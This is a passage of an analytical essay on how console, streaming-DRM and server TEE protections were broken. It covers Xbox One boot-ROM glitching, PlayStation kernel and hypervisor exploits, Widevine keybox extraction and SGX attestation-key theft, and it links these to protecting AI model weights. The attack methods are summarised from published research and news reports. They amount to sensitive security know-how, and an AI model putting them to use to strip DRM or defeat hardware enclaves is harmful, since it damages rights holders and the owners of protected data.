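The attack needs two faults in the same start-up. Early on, the boot ROM runs a loop that sets up a memory protection unit, which restricts the parts of memory that code can run from. The first fault, if well timed, makes the processor skip this loop. Data in memory can then run as code, but the processor does not yet jump to it.

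The other fault supplies that instruction. The boot ROM copies a header, the opening part of the next program, from the flash chip into memory. An attacker can put anything in this header, which is normally harmless because the boot ROM verifies the signature before it runs the program. But when a voltage drop disturbs the copying routine, the processor restores the wrong values when the routine ends and uses some of the attacker's bytes as the address of its next instruction, so it jumps into the header and runs the attacker's code. The boot ROM does its copying in a restricted mode, but the corrupted values also give the attacker's code full control of the security processor.

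The jump into the header would have failed if memory protection had been working. The attack happens before the boot ROM checks any signature or derives any keys, so the attacker can decrypt and replace every later program.

The reported odds of success are about one in a hundred for each fault and one in 10,000 for both together, but they apply only after an attacker has found the right timings. With those timings, the attacker would have about a 63% chance of success within 10,000 attempts and 95% within 30,000. If each attempt took one second, for illustration, the average wait would be nearly three hours, which is too slow for playing games but fast enough for copying a key.

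Microsoft cannot repair the affected consoles because it cannot change their boot ROM or how the chip reacts to a sudden voltage drop. Bliss is therefore a permanent break, and it came about 12 years and four months after the console's launch.

The hack covers only the 2013 hardware, though. Another comment in the same Hacker News discussion says that Chen's team was already working on countermeasures around the time the first model came out. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a Microsoft conference presentation, supports the general point by listing protection against glitching among the features of the Xbox One X, a later model. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes the attack as impractical for widespread use. TechSpot mentions speculation that someone might turn it into a modchip, but expects it mainly to benefit people who preserve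 old games and want to study the console's software. By 2026 Microsoft had moved on to newer consoles, so the keys were worth far less than they would have been in 2014.

### Kernel exploits on the PlayStation 4

Attackers of the PlayStation 4 usually combined two flaws. The first let them run code inside a program that reads outside data, such as the web browser or a game that loads saved files. That program has few privileges, so they needed the second flaw, in the kernel, to take over the operating system.

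fail0verflow's *The First PS4 Kernel Exploit*, published in 2017 by the group that broke the PlayStation 3, explains one such kernel flaw. The kernel kept a list of named objects, and a program could make it treat an object of one type as if it were another. The kernel would then write past the end of the object. An attacker would normally use that to overwrite whatever came next in memory. This didn't work, because Sony had enlarged the kernel's memory pages from 4 KB to 16 KB, and that change had also increased the smallest block of memory the kernel would hand out to 64 bytes. Sony had apparently made the obvious attack impossible by accident, so fail0verflow had to find another one.

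The PlayStation 4's first public break therefore came by 2017, at most about four years after launch. So Chen's 2019 statement that nobody had cracked it for piracy was too generous to Sony, though he may have meant consoles with Sony's fixes installed.

At the end of 2025 hackers found another flaw, this time in the PlayStation 4 version of *Star Wars: Racer Revenge*, and used copies became much more expensive. GamesRadar+'s *Breakthrough PS5 jailbreak that sent Star Wars* reports that the attack, which loaded a tool called Luac0re through the game, still reached the kernel on the PlayStation 4's then-current software in January 2026. Sony could not change the game on discs it had already sold, much as Microsoft could not withdraw the programs on its old Xbox discs.

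The PlayStation 5, which Sony launched in November 2020 and which also runs PlayStation 4 games, resisted the same attack better. An owner could still exploit the game on a current PlayStation 5, but the tool then had to fetch a kernel exploit over the network, a step Sony had blocked in 2023, around version 8 of the system software. People who had bought the game to jailbreak their console could do so only if it still ran older software, and other jailbreaks already existed for those versions.

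### How Sony enforced its updates

Sony cannot force an offline console to update, so an owner can keep an exploit by refusing updates. *PS5 Punya Celah Keamanan Baru, Eksploitasi Relapse Jadi Sorotan*, an Indonesian article that draws on Ars Technica, reports that most earlier PlayStation 5 exploits worked only on old software. Owners therefore had to avoid updates or look for second-hand consoles that nobody had updated.

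As on the PlayStation 3, Sony pressured these owners by requiring recent system software for new games and by banning accounts. HotHardware's *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here* (2026) warns that bans can also apply to the console's hardware identifier, and that a banned owner can lose access to games bought as downloads. These measures work because owners want something that Sony still controls, but they don't protect a game that an attacker has already copied.

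Sony also has a bounty programme that pays people up to $50,000 for reporting a flaw, according to Galván's *As PS5 Jailbreaking Accelerates, Sony Rewards User Who Found Critical Flaw*. That amount isn't comparable to Microsoft's $600, which was the least Microsoft wanted an attack to cost per console. Sony was paying once for a flaw that would otherwise have affected every console with the same software.

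### The PlayStation 5's published keys

On 31 December 2025 somebody published what they said were keys from the PlayStation 5's boot ROM. Sony sets these keys in the main chip during manufacture, so an update cannot change them. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* says that Sony could only put new keys in chips it had yet to manufacture or recall the consoles it had already sold, and calls a recall unlikely.

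Press reports disagreed about how serious this was, and some of the confusion comes from the word "keys". A decryption key lets its holder read the bootloader, the program that the boot ROM starts, but not replace it if the console also checks Sony's signature, because Sony still holds the signing key. Tom's Hardware says that the chip uses the ROM keys to validate the bootloader, which could suggest that anyone with them could forge one. But it also says that the leak would only help hackers decrypt and study the official bootloader, and that it was not a jailbreak.

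Hackers' later work supports the more modest reading. Nobody announced a modified bootloader in the next eleven months, despite strong demand for a permanent jailbreak. All the attacks published that year started with software that was already running. The keys do not themselves provide a bug, but reading the bootloader could still turn one up, and a bug in a program that starts this early would be valuable.

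The evidence that the keys are genuine is also weaker than some coverage implied. Tom's Hardware wrote that they had "allegedly" leaked, and discussed the consequences "assuming they are valid". Its claim that Sony could not fix the problem came from a blog, The Cybersec Guru, and Sony had made no statement. Later in 2026, Clubic's *Votre PS5 réclame encore une mise à jour ?* cited the leak of keys from the processor as an earlier security failure, without saying that the keys might not be genuine.

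Checking the keys would be simple in principle, since only the right key decrypts the bootloader into working machine code, as with the first Xbox. Tom's Hardware does not report that anyone has done this, so the keys are best treated as probably genuine but unconfirmed.

### Relapse

On 29 September 2026 hackers released Relapse, an exploit for the PlayStation 5 and the faster PlayStation 5 Pro. It works on system software versions 7.00 to 13.60 and needs no extra hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *New PS5 Relapse jailbreak enables homebrew and Switch emulation*, a flaw in the console's browser engine gives the attacker initial access, and a kernel flaw then lets them read and write kernel memory. Some earlier exploits could leave the console frozen for up to 50 minutes, an Indonesian article reports, while Relapse takes less than a minute, according to TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak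 works on almost every firmware version* (2026).

Relapse was unusual in the range of versions it worked on. Version 13.60 dated from July, and Sony had replaced it with 14.00 about two weeks before Relapse was released. TechSpot reports that most consoles in shops still had vulnerable software, and that jailbroken consoles could run pirated copies of new games, including *Marvel's Wolverine*, which had come out on 15 September.

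Sony's response was already visible in the same game's firmware requirements. Tom's Hardware reports that the disc version of *Wolverine* required version 13.40 and its latest update required 13.60, both of which Relapse supported. But according to some players, the same update for the downloaded version required 14.00. An owner who installed 14.00 could no longer use the exploit.

Earlier that month, press reports had predicted a jailbreak for the same versions. Parreno (2026) reported in *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* that a hacker known as Jordy had found two "use-after-free" flaws, in which a program keeps using a block of memory after giving it up, so an attacker can fill the block with their own data. Hotz had created much the same situation on the PlayStation 3 with an electrical pulse. Jordy reported the flaws through the bounty programme, learned that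 somebody else had already done so, and announced that the exploit would be published instead. A bounty can therefore speed up publication, because a hacker who reports a flaw second can no longer sell it.

### The hypervisor

A kernel exploit does not give complete control of the PlayStation 5, because a hypervisor beneath the kernel protects the most sensitive memory. For years, hackers had got past it only on very old software. *Le jailbreak de la PS5 franchit un cap décisif* (Matteo, 14 October 2026) reported a hypervisor exploit called Byepervisor Reborn that worked on version 13.60 and earlier. When the console wakes from rest mode, the hypervisor has to set up its protections again, and an address-handling error briefly exposes its own memory. An attacker who already controls the kernel can then read and change the hypervisor.

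That same week, Jordy showed that Sony had paid him $50,000 for a hypervisor flaw he had found with the help of a language model. Tom's Hardware's *Hacker awarded $50k bounty for reporting bug to Sony* (2026) reports that Andy Nguyen, a well-known console hacker, had found the flaw earlier, kept it private and used it to run Linux on the console. Nguyen asked Jordy not to report it until *Grand Theft Auto VI* came out on 19 November, so that people could buy the game and still use Linux. Jordy agreed, but he reported the flaw after learning that another researcher had also found it using a language model, because he didn't want to lose the bounty. Nguyen stopped all his work on the PlayStation 5.

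The two reports may describe the same flaw, since both concern the hypervisor, give 13.60 as the last version that works, and connect the flaw with running Linux. But Matteo says that Sony fixed it in version 14.10, while Tom's Hardware says 14.20. The Linux loader's limit of 13.60 doesn't show which is right, because the loader also needs a kernel exploit, and the published one works only up to that version. Either way, the hypervisor break is not permanent, because an update repairs it. Nguyen's account also implies that at least one person had broken the hypervisor well before the public knew.

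### The weeks around Grand Theft Auto VI

Hackers and Sony both planned around the release of *Grand Theft Auto VI*, the most anticipated game of the year. On 19 October a hacker known as Gezine posted a video showing access to the PlayStation 5's hidden debugging menus on firmware version 14.10, which was less than three weeks old. Normally, only someone who controls the kernel can see these menus. Gezine kept the method private and suggested that they might report it to the bounty programme first, according to Engadget's *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (2026).

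Engadget added that running illegal copies would now also take a hypervisor exploit. Relapse had not needed one on older versions. PlayGround.ru's *Исследователь Gezine заявил об извлечении исполняемого файла игры с PS5* reports Gezine's explanation that the previous ways of copying a game's program out of the console stopped working with the 14 series, and that control of the kernel was no longer enough. If that is right, Sony moved part of the protection beneath the kernel between one version and the next, which it could not have done on the PlayStation 3 because that console's chain of trust was broken.

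Sony then released four updates in about six weeks. The table combines dates from VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* with earlier dates from РБК-Україна's *Злам заради GTA 6* (2026), TechSpot and the Indonesian article.

| Version | Released in 2026 | What hackers had published or claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 13.60 | July | Relapse and a hypervisor exploit, both published |
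| 14.00 | Mid-September | Relapse did not work |
| 14.10 | 1 October | Kernel access on video, method unpublished |
| 14.20 | 21 October | No published jailbreak |
| 14.22 | 2 November | A jailbreak that its authors withheld, and a claim to have copied out a game's program |
| 14.23 | 18 November | Jordy's promise of a jailbreak |
| 14.40 | 3 December | No published jailbreak |

In October, people who had examined the game's files expected it to need version 14.10, and by mid-November they expected 14.22. Sony released 14.23 on the eve of the launch and told players they needed that version. The required version seems to have risen each time hackers caught up.

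According to PlayGround.ru's *GTA 6 не получится запустить бесплатно*, a team planned to release a jailbreak for version 14.22 on 10 November but cancelled for fear of lawsuits, while insisting that the jailbreak was real. No outsider could confirm the jailbreak, or Gezine's claim on 16 November to have extracted a game's program from the same version.

In late November Jordy advised owners who wanted a jailbreak not to update past 14.23. Clubic reports that he promised to publish his method if Sony had not fixed the flaw in that version by 1 January, and that he had not yet checked whether 14.40 fixed it. As of 4 December no public jailbreak worked on 14.40, and published methods worked only on much older versions.

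### Why the Xbox One lasted longer

Kernel exploits appeared on both Microsoft's and Sony's consoles, with very different effects. Collateral Damage, on the Xbox, gave access to the virtual machine for apps, which owners could already use in developer mode, but not to games. Relapse let PlayStation 5 owners run new pirated games until Sony changed the system. The Xbox One has separated apps from games since 2013, so Microsoft had planned for a compromised kernel from the start. The difference in effects is the best evidence that Microsoft's design was better, because it shows what happened after an attack succeeded and so does not depend on how many people had tried.

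Gaasedelen needed two rare faults in one start-up to get past the boot ROM, although he could take as long as he liked and Microsoft could no longer change it. The reset glitch on the Xbox 360 needed one fault, which worked about a quarter of the time on older models of that console.

Design does not explain the whole gap, however, because few people had much reason to attack the Xbox One. A commenter on Hacker News argues that most of its games were also available on PC, often in better versions, so pirates, cheaters and archivists could go there instead. The Xbox One also had fewer fans than the PlayStation 4, so a successful attack would have had fewer users. A popular game can greatly increase interest in an attack. In 2026, according to Engadget, people were interested in a cracked copy of *Grand Theft Auto VI* partly because it was not available on PC at launch and partly because it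 cost $80.

Lack of interest can explain why nobody went further than the apps' virtual machine in 2024, or why no group with a laboratory released the console's keys, but not why the kernel exploit gave attackers so little. Probably the design limited the damage from each flaw, and weak motivation meant people looked for fewer flaws. Two consoles are too few to show how much of the twelve years each cause explains.

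Developer mode explains less, because Microsoft did not open it to ordinary consoles until 2016, and by then the Xbox One had gone unbroken for more than two years. It also offered nothing to pirates, the attackers Chen's $600 target was meant to discourage. It did remove one motive, as expected from Steil's argument about Linux, and it made Collateral Damage nearly pointless for hobbyists. The Hacker News comment about splitting the community fits what Microsoft did, but it is one person's memory of a talk.

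By March 2026, Collateral Damage was the only published break of the Xbox Series X and S, which launched in 2020. These consoles probably inherited the later protections against glitching, so they may well be harder to attack than the one Gaasedelen hacked. But according to the Hacker News discussion, nobody had investigated them with his method, so the lack of other published breaks is weak evidence that they are secure.

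## Widevine key extraction, 2016 to 2026

A console maker can keep modified consoles off its network, but it has little influence over owners who stay offline. A streaming service has more control, because a viewer's device must request a key from a server before it can play a film. Widevine, a DRM system that Google acquired in 2010, handles these requests for Netflix, Disney+ and many other services. *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (Patat, Sabt and Fouque, 2022) puts the number of devices with Widevine at more than five billion.

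Google gives Widevine's full design only to companies that sign a non-disclosure agreement. Patat and colleagues worked it out by reverse engineering the software of four Android phones.

### From the keybox to the film

A service encrypts its films and puts the files on content servers, so it mainly has to protect the content key that decrypts them. A device gets this key through a sequence of secrets, each of which unlocks the next.

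| Secret | Where the device gets it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Keybox, which contains the device key | The factory, or the Widevine software itself on less protected phones | The device certificate |
| Private key of the device certificate | Google's provisioning server, usually once | Licences |
| Licence | Google's licence server, after a check by the streaming service | Content keys |
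| Content key | The licence | The video |

The keybox is 128 bytes long and contains the device key, a number that identifies the device, a token for Google's servers, and a marker and checksum that show whether the keybox is intact. To get a certificate, the device authenticates its request with a key derived from the device key. The server replies with a private key that only this device can decrypt, which the device then re-encrypts and stores.

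To play a film, the device signs a licence request with that private key. The server sends back a session key encrypted for the device, which uses it to derive the keys that decrypt the content keys. Each content key comes with a short record of how long the device may use it and for what. The service can extend the time limit without sending a new key.

Someone who copies a keybox can carry out all these steps on an ordinary computer, and the servers will treat that computer as the original phone. A stolen attestation key lets an attacker impersonate a server in much the same way. The sequence starts one step later in desktop browsers, because the browser's Widevine software contains a certificate's private key instead of a keybox.

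### L1 and L3

Android phones use two Widevine security levels. At L1, the phone's TEE decrypts and processes the video, so the Android operating system should never have access to the keys or the decrypted video. If the phone sends the picture to a television, HDCP is supposed to protect it on the cable. At L3, ordinary software does everything, and the keys are protected only by obfuscation, which makes the program deliberately hard to understand. *Revisiting Widevine L3* (Custodio, 2025) also lists a middle level, L2, where the TEE decrypts the video and ordinary software processes it, but Android doesn't use it.

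L3 serves phones without a suitable TEE, phones whose owners have tampered with them, and most browsers. Services would lose many customers if they refused all of these, so they send lower-quality video instead. A licence can contain several content keys, so a service can encrypt each resolution separately and leave the high-definition keys out of licences for L3 devices. According to Patat and colleagues, L3 devices get less than high definition. *Diving into the depths of Widevine L3*, by the security firm Neodyme, also says that most services reserve their best quality for L1.

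### Why obfuscation does not keep a key secret

The Widevine software has to use its key on a processor the owner controls. The owner can pause the program, read its memory and run it thousands of times with the same input. Obfuscation slows each of these tasks, but the key, or an equivalent, still has to be present when the program needs it.

One common technique, the white-box cipher, merges the key into large lookup tables so that the program can decrypt data without the key ever appearing in memory as a separate number. It is vulnerable to differential fault analysis, a software form of glitching in which the attacker disturbs one step of the calculation and compares the wrong results with the right one.

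To see how this works, suppose the last step of a toy cipher looks up a secret digit in a public table, adds a secret key digit, and outputs only the last digit of the sum.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table entry | 7 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The program outputs 0. The attacker makes it look up the next digit, and the output changes to 6. When the attacker makes it look up the digit after that, the output is 2. The program added the same key each time, so the key cancels out of the differences. The second table entry must therefore be 6 higher than the first, and the third must be 2 higher than the first, counting past 9 back to 0.

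Only digits 3 and 4 fit the first difference, since the table entry goes from 4 to 0 for digit 3 and from 0 to 6 for digit 4. Only digit 3 also fits the second, since the entry two places after it is 6. The program's secret digit was therefore 3. Its table entry is 4, so the key must be 6 to make the output 0.

In a real cipher, the attacker doesn't know the size of the disturbance. But in AES, the standard cipher that Widevine uses, one wrong byte late in the calculation changes exactly four bytes of the output according to a fixed rule, which narrows down the possible keys in a similar way. The Xbox One attackers had to disturb a chip's voltage, and they usually failed. An attacker who runs the program in an emulator, which imitates the phone in software, can skip one instruction at the same point every time.

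### L3 extractions, 2019 to 2025

David Buchanan announced in a 2019 tweet that he had broken L3 in Chrome on Linux by this kind of fault analysis. The tweet is his only available account. Patat and colleagues took it to mean that the white-box cipher protected the video, but Neodyme says the cipher protected the keybox. It isn't clear exactly which key he recovered or what Google changed in response.

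At the end of 2020 Tomer Hadad released a Chrome extension for Windows that contained a private key used by L3. He had extracted the key from a white-box version of RSA, the public-key method used for Widevine's device certificates. The extension let users decrypt videos without repeating his work. Google changed the software, and Hadad then published a full explanation. In November 2020 Google also used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to have the code-hosting site GitHub take down his project and all copies of it.

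Neodyme describes Hadad's target as an updated version of the one Buchanan broke, which would explain why one attack was on AES and the other on RSA. Neodyme also mentions a dispute about who took part in Hadad's work.

Patat, Sabt and Fouque recovered an L3 keybox from a Nexus 5 phone without breaking the obfuscation. They started with the L1 version, which Google had not obfuscated and which contained debugging messages with the names of its functions. Both versions follow the same protocol, so they learned from the L1 version when the L3 version would need its keybox. The L3 code copied the keybox into memory at those moments and released the memory without erasing it. The researchers searched the released memory for data with the length and marker of a keybox and found exactly one match.

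With the keybox, they could work through the remaining steps to the content keys. Google confirmed the flaw, patched it and listed it in the Android security bulletin of August 2021, a year before the paper came out. The patch did not reach phones that no longer received updates, so attackers could still use them. Patat and colleagues point out that L3 devices share the content keys for a given film, so an attacker can choose the weakest phone that a service still supports. The Nexus 5 still ran many streaming apps when they wrote.

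Custodio, who did the Neodyme work, attacked a version of the L3 library from April 2018. Its AES code stood out in a recording of the program's memory use despite the obfuscation, and fewer than ten deliberate faults revealed parts of the key that encrypted the stored keybox. He also confirmed Patat and colleagues' finding that the keybox could be read from memory.

He then reconstructed how L3 makes its keybox. On these phones, the Widevine library generates the keybox the first time it runs, instead of the factory installing it, and uses a key specific to the phone's vendor to make it acceptable to Google. The vendor key is in effect a master key for that vendor's keyboxes, so blocking a stolen keybox is as useless as blocking individual HDCP devices was after the matrix leaked.

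Neodyme writes that Google would have to revoke the vendor keys of every phone with this old version, and that the phones' owners could then no longer watch protected films. It reports no change by Google in response. Later versions of L3 use different cryptography inside the keybox, but an Android 16 emulator appeared to encrypt the stored copy the same way. Neodyme considered the publication harmless because some websites already supplied the decryption keys for L3 videos.

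### A bug inside the TEE

Most Android phones get their TEE from ARM's TrustZone, which gives the processor a second, secure mode with its own small operating system. The hardware stops Android from reading the secure mode's memory. Programs that run in this mode are called trustlets, and Widevine's L1 software is one of them.

In May 2016 Gal Beniamini published an attack on Qualcomm's version of this system on his blog, Bits Please. He chose the Widevine trustlet because it was fairly complex, at about 125 KB, and installed on a very large number of devices. The trustlet accepted about 70 commands, and he found that the phone's own software never used one whole group of them. A command in that group copied data from the sender's request into a fixed area of memory, using a length given in the request without checking it.

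An overlong request overwrote other data in the trustlet, including the addresses of its viewing sessions. By changing these addresses, Beniamini could make the trustlet write random numbers to places he chose. A byte has 256 possible values, so it took an average of 256 tries to get the one he wanted. He used this to replace the address of one of the trustlet's functions, which let him run what he liked inside the TEE. He could also read its encrypted storage, including keys for DRM content.

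The attack started from one of the four Android programs allowed to contact the TEE. That restriction would be a barrier for a malicious app, but less of one for owners attacking their own phones.

Beniamini found the bug on the Nexus 6, the Droid Turbo and the second-generation Moto X, and thought it might affect most Qualcomm-based devices of the time. Google told him in October 2015 that Qualcomm had already discovered it internally, but for some reason the fix had not reached Google's Nexus devices. According to Debian's *CVE-2015-6639*, the bug was present in Android 6.0 until the 1 January 2016 security update, and in Android 5 until a corrected build of version 5.1.1.

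### Old trustlets that still loaded

Attackers could still exploit the flaw after the update. In a post for Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, Beniamini (2017) reported that the Nexus 6 had received a corrected Widevine trustlet but would still load the old one, because its signature was valid. An attacker only had to copy the old file to the phone and start it instead of the new one. Owners of the first Xbox had reinstalled old, signed programs in the same way.

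Qualcomm provided a way to block old, flawed trustlets. Each trustlet's certificate includes a version number, and fuses in the chip can set the lowest version that the TEE will accept. For this to work, phone makers had to raise the numbers when they fixed a flaw. Beniamini checked more than 45 firmware images from Google, Samsung, LG, Motorola and other makers. In all but one, every trustlet still had version number 0.

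Phone makers had some reasons for this. Blowing a fuse in a phone that a customer already uses can be risky. Google let owners of Nexus and Pixel phones install any version of the system software, and a higher minimum would have stopped older versions from working. Qualcomm offered a more precise method that stored a separate minimum for each trustlet in protected memory. But some makers gave many or all of their trustlets the same identifier, so they could not have revoked just one.

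The other widely used TEE on Android phones, made by Trustonic, had the same weakness in versions before 400. According to Beniamini, this affected all Samsung phones with Samsung's own Exynos chips except the Galaxy S8 and S8 Plus.

Beniamini's 2016 attack publicly broke L1, though it is harder to say whether the break was permanent. Qualcomm's design let makers repair some phones by revoking the old trustlet, but almost no maker in Beniamini's collection had done so. For owners of the unrepaired phones, the effect was the same as if revocation had been impossible.

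### Wideshears

*Wideshears* (Zhao, 2021) says that nobody had publicly exploited Qualcomm's TEE in the five years since Beniamini's work. Qi Zhao, a researcher at the Chinese company 360, then exploited it on a Pixel 4 XL. He gave his talk on 6 May 2021 (InfoconDB, *Wideshears*, 2021).

He used another missing check in the Widevine trustlet. A protected video consists of many short pieces, some of which may be unencrypted, and the trustlet copies the unencrypted ones from one area of shared memory to another. The phone sends the length of each piece and its distance from the start of the data. The trustlet checked the length but not the distance, so a false distance could make it copy data to or from its own private memory.

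Zhao still had to find the Widevine trustlet, because the TEE loaded it at a random position. It took up 62 of the 8,704 memory pages reserved for trustlets, so a random guess had about a 1 in 140 chance of hitting it. A wrong guess crashed the trustlet, but it could start again. Zhao reports in the paper accompanying his slides that restarting the Android program that communicates with the trustlet initially took about 20 seconds. At that speed, 140 guesses would take about 47 minutes, but he found a way to make the restarts much faster.

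Once he could read and change the trustlet's memory, he made the trustlet open its stored L1 keybox and copied the keybox out. He did not demonstrate decrypting a film with it. Patat and colleagues later published the steps for decrypting a film with a keybox, which they say are the same on L1 and L3. The two results suggest that a phone's L1 keybox is enough to get high-definition content keys, as long as the service still accepts that phone.

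Zhao doesn't give a patch date. The bug may be CVE-2020-11304, which Qualcomm's *June 2021 Security Bulletin* (2021) describes as an out-of-bounds read in its DRM software caused by a faulty length check. Google's Android security team passed it to Qualcomm, which received it on 3 September 2020 and told phone makers on 7 December. The bulletin lists more than a hundred affected chips. The description and dates fit Zhao's bug, but neither source connects the two.

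Someone may have had a working L1 attack during the five quiet years and kept it secret, since Google or the services can revoke a keybox when they learn about it. Custodio writes that he has also obtained an L1 keybox, "though not the way one might think", but gives no details.

### What a service can refuse

Every licence request includes the phone's model, its Widevine software version and other details, so the service can refuse a single device, a whole model or an old version. Google can also refuse to issue a new device certificate. Revocation depends on recognising individual devices, and Patat and colleagues warn that the same permanent identifiers allow companies to track what people watch without their consent.

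Short licences limit how long a device can play a film before it must ask again, and the service can refuse the new request if it has learned of a problem since the last one. But the genuine Widevine software enforces the time limit. Somebody who has extracted the keys can ignore it, because the content key still decrypts the file after the licence has expired.

If a service revokes one L1 phone, the attacker may extract a key from another phone of the same model. Revoking the whole model would stop that, but it would also lock out every honest owner. The service can instead lower the picture quality for that model, which keeps these customers and gives the attacker a less valuable copy. This works for films because a service can offer several versions and people will still watch the lowest-quality one.

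Services can also leave content unprotected in ways that have nothing to do with device keys. Patat and colleagues found that Netflix encrypted the download addresses for its soundtracks but not the soundtracks. Anyone with an address could download the audio for about 12 hours, without a Netflix account. Netflix had not realised this. Six other services the researchers checked, including Disney+ and Amazon Prime Video, encrypted their audio.

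### Films that are already decrypted

Revocation can keep a compromised phone from getting the next episode of a series, but it does nothing about an episode that somebody has already decrypted. The copy is an ordinary video file that plays without Widevine, so changing the content key would not help either. A streaming service can accept some of these losses because it keeps releasing new films, whereas a copied set of model weights may contain everything the developer wanted to protect.

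According to *Breaking Widevine L3 in Android*, a web page that accompanies the paper by Patat, Sabt and Fouque, their method decrypts a downloaded file in seconds, while recording a two-hour film from the screen takes two hours. A person who already has a working keybox could thus copy a film soon after its release, though only at low resolution on L3.

That describes what is technically possible, but there is little evidence of what pirates do. None of these researchers measured how soon after release the first copies of new films appeared, or how often the copies came from a broken Widevine device. Neodyme's remark that websites supply L3 keys shows that extraction had become a service, but not how soon copies followed a release. The researchers also don't say how many devices Google and the services have revoked, or how quickly. A useful study would record each early copy's resolution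 as well as its date. A high-definition copy from a service that reserves that quality for L1 would point to a failure of L1 or of something after it, such as the cable, while a low-resolution copy could have come from any old phone.

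## Server chips that hide data from their operator, 2015 to 2026

Streaming services rely on a phone's TEE to protect their highest-quality video. For 4K Blu-ray discs on home computers, the film industry relied on Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a TEE that Intel introduced in 2015. Intel later dropped SGX from its consumer processors but kept it in server chips. Cloud companies now offer it and several newer TEEs for confidential work, including running AI models.

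### 4K discs on home PCs

SGX lets a program create an enclave, a protected area of memory that the operating system and the hypervisor cannot read. Its security is designed to depend only on the processor and a few small enclaves signed by Intel. One of these holds the attestation key and signs statements about the other enclaves. In the original scheme, whoever received a statement forwarded it to Intel, which checked the signature and reported whether the processor had all its security fixes.

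*Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (Brinkmann, 2022) lists SGX among the licensing requirements for 4K Blu-ray discs, along with HDCP 2.2 on the cable. According to *Full AACSess*, the abstract of a Chaos Computer Club talk on the discs' encryption scheme, AACS 2, playing them on a PC required Windows 10, a seventh- to tenth-generation Intel processor and CyberLink's PowerDVD software. Programs that played ordinary Blu-ray discs contained the disc keys, but PowerDVD had to get the keys for 4K discs from CyberLink's server. Its SGX enclave sent the server a signed statement, and the server replied with the keys if it accepted the statement.

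Van Schaik, Seto, Yurek and colleagues (2022), in *SGX.Fail*, showed how to get the disc keys without an enclave. They used Foreshadow, a side-channel attack from 2018, to extract the attestation key from a laptop processor that lacked Intel's latest fixes. Then they ran CyberLink's enclave code as an ordinary program and used the stolen key to sign a statement that it was running inside SGX. CyberLink's server accepted the statement and sent the disc keys, which the researchers used to play a 4K disc in the free video player VLC on a Linux computer without SGX.

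The same delivery included the key to PowerDVD's encrypted copy of the AACS 2 code. The licensing body had never published a specification and required companies to obfuscate or encrypt the code. But CyberLink had also shipped a nearly identical unprotected copy, apparently a debugging file that it should not have released. Van Schaik and colleagues considered AACS 2 technically well designed and blamed its failure on its dependence on SGX.

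### Fixes that arrived late

Intel's service reported the processor as out of date, so CyberLink could have refused it. CyberLink accepted such machines because updating them was hard for ordinary users. SGX's security cannot depend on the operating system, so Intel's fixes reached PCs through updates to the motherboard's start-up software. Van Schaik and colleagues tracked six serious flaws across six motherboard makers and found that the makers took about 52 days after a flaw became public to release updates for half their products. Owners then usually had to install the update by hand, and the researchers suspected that many never did. If CyberLink had insisted on fully updated machines, it would have locked out many customers who had bought their discs legally.

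Intel's withdrawal of SGX made this worse. Brinkmann reported in January 2022 that Intel's processors lacked the feature from the eleventh generation on. *SGX.Fail* came out months later, so the Blu-ray attack cannot have caused the withdrawal. But the newest PCs could no longer play the discs, and the machines that could were getting older and accumulating flaws. Van Schaik and colleagues expected CyberLink to keep trusting those older machines. They recommended giving small groups of customers different disc keys, so that the licensing body could trace a pirated copy to a group and revoke that group's key for future films.

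Each revoked processor made attestation slower under Intel's original scheme, which protected privacy by not revealing which processor had signed a statement. The researchers calculated that someone who extracted and published about 720,000 keys from one group of processors could make each attestation in that group take about an hour. They estimated that this attack would cost $36 million.

The same team attacked Secret Network, a blockchain that used SGX to keep its transactions private. Every participating server stored the same secret seed in an enclave, and the network had not changed it since launching in 2020. The researchers bought a server with a flaw that had been public since August 2022, registered it as a member and extracted the seed, which could decrypt every past transaction. Intel's service still approved such servers because Intel was giving manufacturers months to distribute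 the fix.

Secret Network stopped new registrations in early October. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, on the researchers' website SGX.Fail, explains that an attacker needed to act quickly only to register. Anyone who already had the encrypted seed on a vulnerable machine could extract it later without contacting the network again. A customer with encrypted model weights and the means to unlock them would be in the same position if a flaw in the server's chip became public a year later.

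### Whole virtual machines

Newer server TEEs, such as Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect an entire virtual machine instead of a small enclave. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the benefit of a TEE as letting the company running the chip, the company securing it and the owner of the data be three different parties.

In AMD's design, the hypervisor still decides which physical memory each virtual machine uses, so it could try to swap one block for another or put back old data. Asad and colleagues explain that the hardware prevents this with a table that records who owns each page of memory. The hardware also encrypts a virtual machine's working state whenever the hypervisor takes over. The hypervisor can still refuse to run the machine, but it should not be able to read or secretly change what the machine computes.

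On home PCs, SGX covered at most 512 MB of memory and could detect altered or replayed data. To protect up to 1 TB on servers, Intel switched to simpler encryption without these checks, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). Microsoft had faced a similar tradeoff with the Xbox 360, whose checksums covered only 4 MB of its 512 MB.

Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Nvidia began shipping the H100, a GPU with a confidential mode, in 2023, according to a timeline on Unmitigated Risk, a security commentator's site. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that Nvidia's own documents describe parts of the design only sparsely, and studies the driver software to work out the rest.

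The GPU can sign a statement that it is genuine and in confidential mode. A program on the main processor loads the model, sends the GPU its instructions and collects the results. That program runs in a TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machine and checks the GPU's statement. A remote AI developer can rely on the check only if the processor's own statement correctly identifies the program. Somebody who can forge the processor's statement can therefore also make false claims about the GPU.

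### Equal data, equal ciphertext

The server processors encrypt each small block of memory using only a secret key and the block's address. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the processor sends the same ciphertext (encrypted data) to the memory module both times. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption. Someone watching this traffic can't calculate the value from the ciphertext, but can recognise a ciphertext whose value they already know.

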